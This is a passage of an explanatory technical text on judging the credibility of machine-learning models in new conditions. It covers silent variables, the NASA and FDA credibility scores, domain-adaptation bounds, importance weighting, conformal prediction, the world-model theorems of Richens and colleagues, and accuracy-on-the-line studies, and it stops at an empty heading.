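The trial shows that engineers can carry out the procedure on a learned model, but a pass may not mean as much as it does for a simulation. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that 35 specialists supported, argues that in medicine, at least, a pass means less. Its main reason concerns the choice of inputs.

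A physics-based model starts from laws that specify which quantities matter. If the laws are right and properly applied, nothing outside the inputs can change the outcome significantly, so two patients with the same inputs should have the same outcome, whichever hospital they come from. If the model's error also varies smoothly as the inputs change, good results at the tested points are evidence about the points around them. Trust in the model for a new case then depends on applicability, which is whether the case falls within the limits of both the laws and the tests.

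The developers of a learned model have no such laws for deciding which inputs to include, so they choose quantities that correlate with the outcome in their training data. A quantity that hardly varied in those data shows little or no correlation, so they may leave it out even if it has a large effect. Aldieri and colleagues call such a quantity "silent".

Suppose a model predicts the level of a drug in the blood from the dose and the patient's weight. The true level also depends on the kidneys, and doubles when they work half as well. All the patients in the training data had kidney function within 5% of normal, so leaving kidney function out of the model causes an error of only about 5%, which may be acceptable. A new patient whose kidneys work half as well as normal will have twice the predicted level. But if that patient's dose and weight are ordinary, both inputs lie inside the domain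 of validation, so requirement 26 does not call for a placard.

A domain of validation is a region of the model's inputs, so we cannot use it to detect a change in something that is not an input. This model lacks a cue it should have used, while the background model in the cows-and-camels example relied on one it should have ignored. Neither fault could be detected from the training data, because in each case a quantity that varies in the world did not vary freely in the data.

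Aldieri and colleagues confusingly describe a learned model's inputs as sufficient but perhaps not necessary. In ordinary logic, inputs are insufficient if they omit a cause and unnecessary if they are superfluous, though the paper's argument doesn't depend on these labels.

Viceconti and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to certify a model only for cases like those in its test sets, and to widen its permitted use as developers collect more varied tests. Regulators would approve the model on condition that its developers keep retesting it in settings different enough to reveal unknown influences. A developer could then enter the market with a modest amount of data and a narrow use. The drawback is that doctors cannot use the model on a new kind of patient until someone has tested it on such patients. This is prudent, but it doesn't provide a way to judge a model before it has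 a track record.

The second remedy is a safety layer, a check that compares each new patient with the patients in the training and test data on as many measurements as possible, including those the model does not use. If the patient seems to come from a different population, the system makes no prediction or warns the doctor. In the drug example, a safety layer that included kidney function would catch the problem. A safety layer requires extra data collection. In an example from Aldieri and colleagues, a model needs only five of twenty available measurements, but its developers would still have to record all twenty for everyone in the training and test sets.

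False alarms are another problem. A simple safety layer that flags anyone outside the middle 99% on any of twenty unrelated measurements will flag 18% of ordinary patients. Better statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs can reduce this figure, but no detector can pick up a change in something that nobody measured. Aldieri and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that every necessary quantity is observable.

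### Where the analogy holds

The silent variable is one difference between simulations and learned models. Other differences appear at each stage of the assessment and range from small to very large, depending on the learned model.

Verification depends on having equations. An engineer can check a heat-flow program without new measurements by solving the same equations on a finer grid and seeing whether the answer changes. A learned model usually has no specification beyond matching its data, so engineers can check the training software for bugs but can't verify the fitted rule in the same way. A surrogate is an exception because the simulation it copies serves as its specification and can supply the right answer for any input. Its developers can also vary every simulation input over its full range, as Viceconti and colleagues did, so that the training data show how each one affects the output.

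Aldieri and colleagues call a model credible only if its error never exceeds the permitted maximum anywhere within the model's limits. This is stricter than reliability, since a reliable model may still be badly wrong on rare occasions. No finite set of tests can establish credibility alone, as they acknowledge, but if the error varies smoothly, tests also limit how large it can be at nearby untested points. For example, if the error is at most 3% at every tested temperature and can change by no more than 1 percentage point per degree, it is at most 5% at any temperature within two degrees of a test.

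Physics often provides grounds for such a limit. Under the equations for a heated plate, the temperature cannot jump between neighbouring points, and engineers often know where to expect abrupt changes, such as the load at which a column buckles. A learned model has no such grounds unless its designers build them in. The test by Viceconti and colleagues, which changed inputs by 1%, is a reasonable start but an uncertain guide for a model made of decision trees. Such a model's output changes in steps, so a small change in input may leave the output the same even when a jump is close by. The test also measures how smoothly the output varies, but the argument requires the error to vary smoothly, and the error depends on the true value as well as the output.

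Learned models have an advantage in sensitivity analysis. To earn a 4 for this factor, engineers must know how the results respond to most of the inputs and to many combinations of them. This can take months with a slow simulation, but a fast learned model can run through millions of variations. As part of validation, NASA also wants engineers to check that the model and the real system are sensitive to the same things to a similar degree. This check could expose the background model, because its answer changes with the colour of the ground, which has no effect on whether the animal is a cow or a camel.

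V&V 40 and the FDA draft both begin with a specific question, and this is where the analogy is weakest for general-purpose systems. The hip surrogate takes a short list of numbers, each with a known range, but a chatbot accepts any text, so there is no obvious way to draw a region around the tested cases. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar difficulty with images, where new examples almost never fall between old ones. A hospital could still assess a chatbot for a narrow context of use, such as summarising discharge letters, but the result would apply only to that task and to the kinds of letter in the test.

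Assessors also need access to the training data. NASA notes that they may be unable to examine a commercial model or its training data, and that developers of "open" models often release the parameters but not the data. This can make evaluation difficult or impossible. An assessor who knows nothing about the data would have to score their origin as 0. Without the data, assessors also cannot see which quantities hardly varied, so they cannot look for silent variables.

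The analogy fails most clearly on NASA's suggestion that developers show they have enough data to fit every parameter. In a simulation, a parameter such as the stiffness of a metal has a meaning of its own, and engineers can measure it in a separate experiment. A parameter in a neural network usually has no such meaning. If a layer has 100 units, reordering them along with their connections leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. There are about 10^158 possible orders, so no amount of data can determine the individual parameter values, only how the network as a whole responds to inputs. Developers who took the suggestion literally would have to reject almost every neural network, including many that work well. It would be more useful for them to show that they have enough data to determine the model's outputs in the conditions where people will use it.

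### Simulations are partly fitted too

The comparison so far makes simulations look better grounded than they are, because they are rarely pure deductions from physics. Engineers calibrate them by adjusting their parameters until the results agree better with a referent. NASA also allows for a "model uncertainty factor", a correction to the results based more on past experience than on data. In medicine, the physics covers only part of the problem, and many physics-based models leave out much of the human body on the assumption that it doesn't matter. Viceconti and colleagues concede that developers of physics-based medical models can rarely rule out unknown influences, and suggest that such models might also need monitoring after release.

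Assessors could go further and treat every simulation as a data-driven model whose form and inputs someone chose in advance. They would then ask the same questions about both kinds of model, and the physics would count as evidence for the choice of inputs, but not as conclusive evidence. This seems a sensible way to organise an assessment, because engineers would have to justify their equations too.

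Simulations can start with more evidence behind them than learned models. Engineers have tested the equations for heat flow in engines, buildings and earlier spacecraft, and those tests support a simulation that uses the same equations for a new spacecraft, much as the records of older systems can inform an assessor's prior confidence in a driverless car. The rule inside a learned model usually has no record beyond its own training and test data. But earlier tests of a simulation's equations can't support its developers' decisions about what to leave out, and a model of the human body involves many such decisions.

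Developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by building physical laws into a model's training. Aldieri and colleagues consider such hybrids promising, partly because the laws can reduce the risk that a model learns spurious associations. Viceconti and colleagues would still trust a hybrid only under tested conditions, because its learned part could have missed a variable.

### A surrogate just outside its tested range

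An invented example shows how NASA's assessment works just outside the range of a model's data. Engineers want to predict how intense the heating of a capsule's heat shield will be when the capsule enters the atmosphere at 11.3 km/s. They have a detailed simulation that takes days to run and a learned surrogate that produces a result immediately. Measurements have confirmed the simulation from 7 to 11 km/s, and the engineers trained and tested the surrogate on simulated entries in the same range. Earlier projects used both models for similar capsules.

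Neither model can get a 4 for this use, because 11.3 km/s is outside the domain of validation. A 3 requires that the use lie within the domain of verification and differ only in minor ways from earlier uses. The simulation can qualify, because engineers can check that it solves its equations accurately at 11.3 km/s. The surrogate can qualify only if they have compared it with the simulation at speeds above 11 km/s. Otherwise it gets a 2, which requires that the use lie within the model's limits and differ only moderately from earlier ones. Even a 2 is weak evidence here, because a neural network returns a number for any speed, so its limits are whatever its developers declare.

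Both models need a placard. The first two entries, which limit was exceeded and by how much, are easy to fill in. The engineers exceeded the domain of validation by 0.3 km/s, or about 3% of the highest tested speed. The third entry, the likely effect on the results, is harder. For the simulation, they can reason from the physics. If the heating grows with the cube of the speed, it will be 8.4% higher at 11.3 km/s than at 11 km/s. They can also ask whether an effect that was negligible at lower speeds, such as radiation from the hot gas in front of the capsule, starts to matter.

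With the surrogate, the answer depends on how it was built.

Suppose two surrogates match the simulation perfectly up to 11 km/s. One consists of decision trees, which give the same answer for every speed above the highest in their training data. The other is a common type of neural network whose predictions continue in a straight line above that speed. The table gives the heating as a percentage of its value at 11 km/s.

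| Entry speed | Cube law | Neural network | Decision trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11.0 km/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 11.3 km/s | 108.4 | 108.2 | 100 |
| 13.0 km/s | 165.1 | 154.5 | 100 |

At 11.3 km/s the network is almost exact, while the trees underestimate the heating by about 8%, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Both surrogates would get the same score, because they passed the same tests and exceed the same limit by the same amount. To complete the placard, the engineers have to know how each surrogate behaves beyond its data, or run the simulation at the new speed. A few runs between 11 and 12 km/s would take some days, and if a surrogate matched them, the engineers could use it for thousands of other entries in that range. The results would still need a placard, because no measurement has confirmed the simulation itself above 11 km/s.

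## What mathematics can guarantee about unseen conditions

Test results alone could not show the engineers which heat-shield surrogate to trust above 11 km/s, so they needed physics or further simulation runs. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that extrapolation always needs outside knowledge of this kind. Other theorems give guarantees about new conditions, but each rests on an assumption. Such a guarantee is useful only if someone has grounds for believing the assumption before the model is used.

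### No free lunch

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no for ten inputs that never appeared in its training data. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of right answers. If all of these are equally likely, whatever the training data contained, any model gets five answers right on average, however many examples it was trained on. For every set in which the model is right about a given input, another set differs only on that input, and there the model is wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that every classifier has the same test error averaged over all possible distributions, because each distribution on which it does well has an "inverse" on which it does badly.

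The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible list of answers, and nearly all such lists are patternless. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most one list in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the list itself. Real problems are usually far more regular, so the theorem doesn't imply that all learning methods are equally good in practice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that learning provably works if we assume a general bias towards structured environments and choose the simplest theory that fits the data. The usual reason for assuming this is that it has worked so far, but the treatise acknowledges that this reasoning is itself an extrapolation.

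The theorem also doesn't undermine held-out scores on familiar cases. If the world had no patterns, nearly every model would score about 50% on held-out examples, so a score of 99% is strong evidence of a pattern. But it isn't evidence that the pattern holds for inputs the training distribution never produces.

According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a learning algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the functions it has to learn. This also applies to anyone who picks models by their held-out scores, since they are in effect running a learning algorithm, and preferring high scores amounts to an assumption about which functions are likely. For a trained model, the corresponding assumption is its inductive bias, which researchers can probe with tests described later.

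### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compared two particular settings instead of averaging over all possible ones. The old setting supplied labelled training data, and the new one is where people want to use the model. For any model chosen from a given class of rules, they proved that

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ.

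Held-out examples give an estimate of the first term. The second depends on the divergence d between the two settings. Two rules in the class may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the total error of the best joint rule, the single rule in the class whose errors in the old and new settings have the lowest sum.

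The proof starts from the fact that, in the new setting, the model can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in the old setting, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The model's error in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting plus ½d plus λ, the sum of the best joint rule's errors in the two settings.

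Suppose the class contains only the shape model and the background model from the cows-and-camels example, and 10% of the new photographs have crossed cues. The two models never disagree in the old setting and disagree on 10% of the new photographs, so ½d is 0.10. The shape model errs on 1% of photographs in each setting, so λ is 0.02. Both models have an old error of 0.01, so the bound for each is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.13, or 13%. The background model's actual error is 10.8%, close to the bound, and the shape model's is 1%. The bound is correct for both, but it doesn't show which is better because they had the same error in the old setting.

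Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs alone by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, using models that judged whether a review was positive. Models made more errors on clothing reviews when they had been trained on types of product further from clothing by this measure. But the estimates were too large to give a useful guarantee. For books and DVDs, the estimated divergence alone was well above one half, which allows an error rate worse than guessing. The estimate can also be too low. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the divergence, and computing one is intractable even for simple linear models.

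The full bound has a further term for the limited number of unlabelled examples:

4√( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number from each setting, 1 − δ is the confidence level and v measures how flexible the class of rules is. Ben-David and colleagues left this term out of their comparison because they had thousands of unlabelled reviews. But v was 1,601 for their models, so with 5,000 reviews from each setting the term is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what an error in a new setting depends on than for calculating one.

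The λ term is different because more unlabelled data would not help to estimate it. A rule that treats "lightweight" as praise may work for laptops and fail for novels. Finding out whether any single rule works in both settings requires correct answers from the new one, and anyone who had enough of those to estimate λ would hardly need the old data. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. This assumption was reasonable, but it came from their knowledge of English rather than from the data.

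*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a cleverer method can't avoid the problem. In one of its constructions, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The old inputs are the odd-numbered points, and the right answer for all of them is no. The new inputs are the even-numbered points, and the right answer is either yes for all of them or no for all of them. Splitting the line at any one point barely separates the old inputs from the new ones, and no input has two different right answers. Still, the data don't show which possibility is true. Any method's error rates on the new inputs under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so it does no better than chance under at least one of them.

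Real answers rarely alternate so finely, and an expert would usually assume that the answers for the new points are also all no, but that assumption relies on knowledge that isn't in the data. The same construction shows that no method can predict accuracy from unlabelled data without a further assumption.

### Reweighting old cases

Under a covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, developers can estimate a model's error in the new setting from old labelled cases, by giving each case a weight:

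w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

The weight is how many times more common the input is in the new setting. This method is called importance weighting.

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 labelled held-out cases, 990 from region A and 10 from region B, and these shares match the old population. In the new setting, half the patients will come from region B, so each B case gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each A case a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. If the model was wrong on 20 A cases and 3 B cases, its raw error is 2.3% and its reweighted error is 16%.

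The second figure is fairer but much less certain. If the model had been right about one more patient from region B, that figure would have been 11%. A common rule of thumb for this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 1,000² divided by about 25,250, or roughly 40, so the 1,000 cases give about as much precision as 40 cases drawn from the new setting.

| Cases from region B among 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
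| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | none exists | none |

When B is rare, the effective sample is about four times the number of B cases, however many A cases there are. If the old population contained nobody from region B, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. *JAWS* (2022) gives the formal condition that rules this out, absolute continuity, which requires any group of inputs with a nonzero probability in the new setting to have had a nonzero probability in the old one. Mohri's course slides for *Advanced Machine Learning* pair a similar condition with the requirement that the correct labelling be the same in both settings. Even when the old population includes B, a sample can miss it by chance. If B made up 0.1% of that population, a sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no B cases to apply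 the weight to.

Anyone can work out the weights for two regions by counting, but for photographs the weights are ratios between two probability densities in thousands of dimensions. Describing each input in more detail makes its right answer more likely to stay fixed, but leaves fewer old cases that match the description.

Reweighting can also be used to train a model, where it can do serious harm if the right answers have changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* includes a pair of tasks that show this. In one version, old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is yes except between 0.7 and 0.9. The permitted rules answer yes below some threshold and no above it. The best threshold for the old data is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9.

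Now suppose all the new inputs lie above 0.9. Reweighting ignores the old cases below 0.9 and moves the threshold up to 1. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the right answer above 0.9 is still yes, but raises it from zero to 100% if the right answer there has changed to no. The labelled old data and the unlabelled new data are the same in both tasks, so a developer with only those data could not know whether to reweight.

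### Ranges with a guaranteed hit rate

A doctor may care less about a model's average error than about how far off a particular prediction could be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, puts a range around each prediction and guarantees how often the ranges will contain the true value.

In the simplest version, a developer takes 99 held-out cases, measures how far off the model was on each, and finds the 90th smallest error. The developer then adds a margin of that size on both sides of every new prediction. If a new case comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest and falls within the margin. The argument works for any model, although a bad model gets wide ranges.

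The 90% is an average over many repetitions, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes, and isn't guaranteed for each kind of case. If region B supplies 1% of patients, the ranges could miss the true value for all of them and still contain it for 90% of patients overall. If region B later supplied half the patients, that figure would fall to about 45%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restored the guarantee by weighting the held-out errors as in importance weighting. The new case gets a weight too, and the method treats its error as infinite because it is still unknown. With ten B cases among 1,000, a new patient from region B has a weight of 50 out of a total of 1,050, or 4.8%. A 90% range can leave out up to 10% of the total weight, so the range is still finite. With only four B cases, the new patient's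 share would be 11%, and the range would have to include every possible value. A doctor can't use such a range, but it clearly shows that the old data contain too few cases from region B.

The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the predicted ranges contain the true value. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage when the test cases resembled the old ones. Coverage fell to 82.2% when the researchers sampled the test cases unevenly to create a covariate shift. With the correct weights, it rose to 90.8%, though it varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

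This was a favourable test, because Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift and so knew the exact weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the guarantee needs a true covariate shift and weights that are exact or closely approximated. Developers can estimate the weights if they have many unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The new distribution must also be fixed in advance. It isn't fixed if, for example, a laboratory uses the model to choose which molecules to measure next, because the inputs then depend on the training data.

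A weaker guarantee is available without weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes results that limit the loss of coverage when the shift is limited. For example, if no event becomes more than 5 percentage points more or less likely, a 90% range still has at least 85% coverage. To use this guarantee, someone has to know the size of the shift, but Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that finite samples can't give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions.

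### Agents that cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a model that performs well under every shift of a certain kind must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It can predict what will happen when someone changes a variable from outside, which a list of correlations cannot do.

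The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision to earn a score. Its regret is the difference between the score it can expect and the best expected score possible. The agent must have low regret under all "local interventions", which force a variable to some value, or transform it, without regard to the other variables, and under all random mixtures of these. There are three further assumptions:

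- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, as when a program classifies an image.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

The result applies even when the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes it stronger, because coping with an unannounced shift takes at least as much knowledge.

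The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a program guesses each morning whether a lawn is wet and earns a point for each correct guess. When someone forces the sprinkler off, the lawn is wet on 30% of mornings, but the tester doesn't know this figure. The tester tells the program that with probability q the sprinkler has been forced off, and otherwise someone has soaked the lawn with a hose. The best guess is "dry" when q is near 1 and "wet" when q is near 0. The two guesses are equally good at q ≈ 0.714, where the chance of a wet lawn, 1 − 0.7q, is one half. The tester can vary q, see where the program switches its guess, and calculate the 30% from that value.

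The tester repeats this with the sprinkler forced on and finds, say, 80%. The difference shows that the sprinkler affects the lawn. Since the tester learned both probabilities from the program's choices and the scoring rule, the choices must have contained that information. Richens and Everitt extend this procedure step by step to every variable that influences the score.

An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. If the program's accuracy can be up to 5 percentage points below that of the best possible guesser, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, and the tester learns only that the true figure is between 26% and 33%. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

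The theorem doesn't allow a tester to infer robustness from good behaviour on a few shifts. A program that had only stored "dry" for sprinkler off and "wet" for sprinkler on would have zero regret in both tests. Those answers fit any probability below 50% in the first test and any above 50% in the second, so the program could still fail on the mixtures. To apply the theorem, the tester would already need to know that the program does well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't cover this.

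Conversely, an accurate causal model is provably enough to work out good decisions under these shifts. But an agent that has such a model may not use it well, so finding one inside an agent doesn't establish robustness either.

The theorem is more useful for showing a developer, before any training, which guarantees are impossible. Suppose the developer has only pairs of features and labels from one setting. Without further assumptions, such data generally can't settle whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. A training method that guaranteed low regret under both covariate and label shifts would reveal the direction of cause, so no method can give that guarantee from those data alone.

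### Agents that cope with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern what each action does never change. The agent's choices are not random. For every goal made up of at most n successive steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Its choices then determine P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

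√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent switches. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 30% of attempts. A tester asks it to choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Each goal begins with a different action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. The second goal is easier when r is small, but the first becomes easier as r increases. A perfect robot switches when r is about 30, which lets the tester infer that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

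For a failure rate of 10% and goals of 51 steps, the bound allows an error of about 0.105 when P is one half. Making the error ten times smaller would take goals about a hundred times as long. With 51-step goals, if an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous result, the permitted error is almost seven times that probability, so a very capable agent need not have learned that the disaster can happen. Agents that care only about the immediate result of one action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

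The algorithm worked better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound uninformative, yet the algorithm recovered the probabilities with a low average error. But the environment was tiny, and an average can hide large errors on rare events.

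Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although random behaviour yields a less accurate model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that an agent may need an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether it succeeds. Its model could then have large errors elsewhere, including in states that become important only when conditions change.

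The result from Richens and colleagues assumes that the environment stays the same, which is its most important limitation for judging a model in new conditions. An agent that can pursue any goal in a building has shown that it knows how that building works, but it may not know what would happen if someone changed the locks. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

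### What anyone can check beforehand

| Result | What it rests on | Can anyone check this before deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on error in a new setting | One rule in the class works well in both settings | Not without labels from the new setting |
| Importance weighting and weighted conformal prediction | The right answer for each input stays the same | Not without labels from the new setting |
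| The same two methods | Old data cover every kind of new case, and the weights are accurate | Partly, with enough unlabelled inputs from the new setting |
| Causal models from robust agents | Low regret under every local intervention and mixture | Tests can disprove it but not prove it |
| World models from general agents | Success at a wide range of goals in an unchanging environment | Partly for the goals, but not that the environment will stay the same |

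Unlabelled data can reveal a missing region or a large divergence, which is good reason not to trust a model, but they can't establish that the right answers have stayed the same. A modest number of labels can be more useful than any of these assumptions. If 100 labelled cases are drawn at random from the new setting, the general bound for held-out examples guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the model's error there is at most 14 percentage points above its error rate on those cases, however the two settings are related. When nobody can get such labels, the case for the assumption has to come from domain knowledge, such as a physician's reasons for thinking that a disease looks the same on scans from both hospitals.

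## Tests on shifted data and measures of distance from the training set

Developers could learn a good deal from a hundred labelled cases from a new setting, but they often have none before a model goes into use. They can still test the model on data that differ from its training data in known ways, such as photographs with artificial fog or scans from another make of camera. Each such stress test measures performance under one particular change. Researchers have run these tests on thousands of models, partly to find out how well one result predicts another.

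### Fifty models that differ only by chance

A neural network's parameters start at random values, and it usually receives its training examples in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

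| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the fifty ResNets would beat the worst by about half a point on ordinary photographs and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. The larger model did better on every test, but its copies still differed, and on photographs with changed contrast they differed more than the ResNets did. The ordinary score didn't help identify the copies that did well on the stress tests, because its correlation with each of these stress-test scores was too weak to distinguish from zero. The correlations between the stress tests were also too weak to distinguish from zero.

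The spread in results between copies of a model trained with different seeds helps to explain why the model fails. Sometimes the training data favour the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so any model that scored well on those images would probably use them, whatever its seed. If copies that differ only in their seed fail to different degrees, the training data fit more than one rule, and chance determines which one each copy learns. This is called underspecification, and it is the more hopeful case because a developer may be able to select or train for the better rule without losing ordinary accuracy.

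The same study's medical example was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies, which differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored the copies by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was to be expected, because only 287 images came from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies also gave probabilities that were about equally accurate on the four familiar cameras but not on the new one.

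A stress-test result therefore belongs to one trained model and, like a track record, may not carry over to a retrained copy.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy can be an excellent guide to choosing among models with very different scores, but it is a poor one when the scores are nearly equal. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar held-out data. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

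On these axes, the points often fell very close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later dataset collected in much the same way. A line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Neural networks and much older methods lay on the same line. A larger training set or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it.

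Models generally did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. A line like this gives the size of the drop, while the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives only an upper limit.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Imagine two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. New conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also push them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

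Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%. The random push hardly matters, because in a high-dimensional space it is almost at right angles to the direction each model relies on. The explanation therefore assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned.

The pattern did not hold on slides of breast tissue from different hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The pattern was also weaker when the researchers added plain noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line then accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical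 structure as the images.

A hospital choosing a tissue model would want to know beforehand whether its case resembled the satellite images or the slides. The accuracy plot can't show this, because making it requires labels from the new setting.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this that works surprisingly often. They replaced accuracy with agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer, and which anyone can measure without knowing the right answers. The basic procedure has four steps:

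1. Collect several neural networks trained for the task, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar labelled data.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the familiar data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
3. Plot the pairs on probit axes. If they don't form a line, stop.
4. If they do, assume that accuracy follows the same line, and use it to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new setting.

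For CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated snow, the agreement line had a slope of 0.766 and an intercept of −0.266. A network with 95% ordinary accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. For that network, the agreement line gives a probit value of 0.994 on the snow photographs, or 84.0% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 83.3%.

A refined version of the method was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the snow and for the satellite images. It was off by 5.5 points for the tissue slides, but the agreement plot for those slides had no clear line either, so a developer would have had a warning. Versions of a single network saved at different stages of training can replace the separate networks, though the errors are slightly larger.

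The warning doesn't always appear. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement points formed an almost perfect line, but it differed slightly from the accuracy line, and the unlabelled data could not have revealed the difference. For a network with 95% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The average error on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points, although the paper reports an error of 2 points or less wherever the pattern holds.

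Any such estimate needs an assumption, which here is roughly that networks make different mistakes. If every network in the cows-and-camels example had learned to classify animals by background, they would all agree on the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach. The method would then predict 99% accuracy on photographs with swapped backgrounds, when the true accuracy is 1%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a milder version of this problem. The agreement pattern almost matched the accuracy pattern when the data had no spurious correlation, but lay above it when there was one. Agreement is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy when networks share a shortcut.

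### When higher scores go with worse performance

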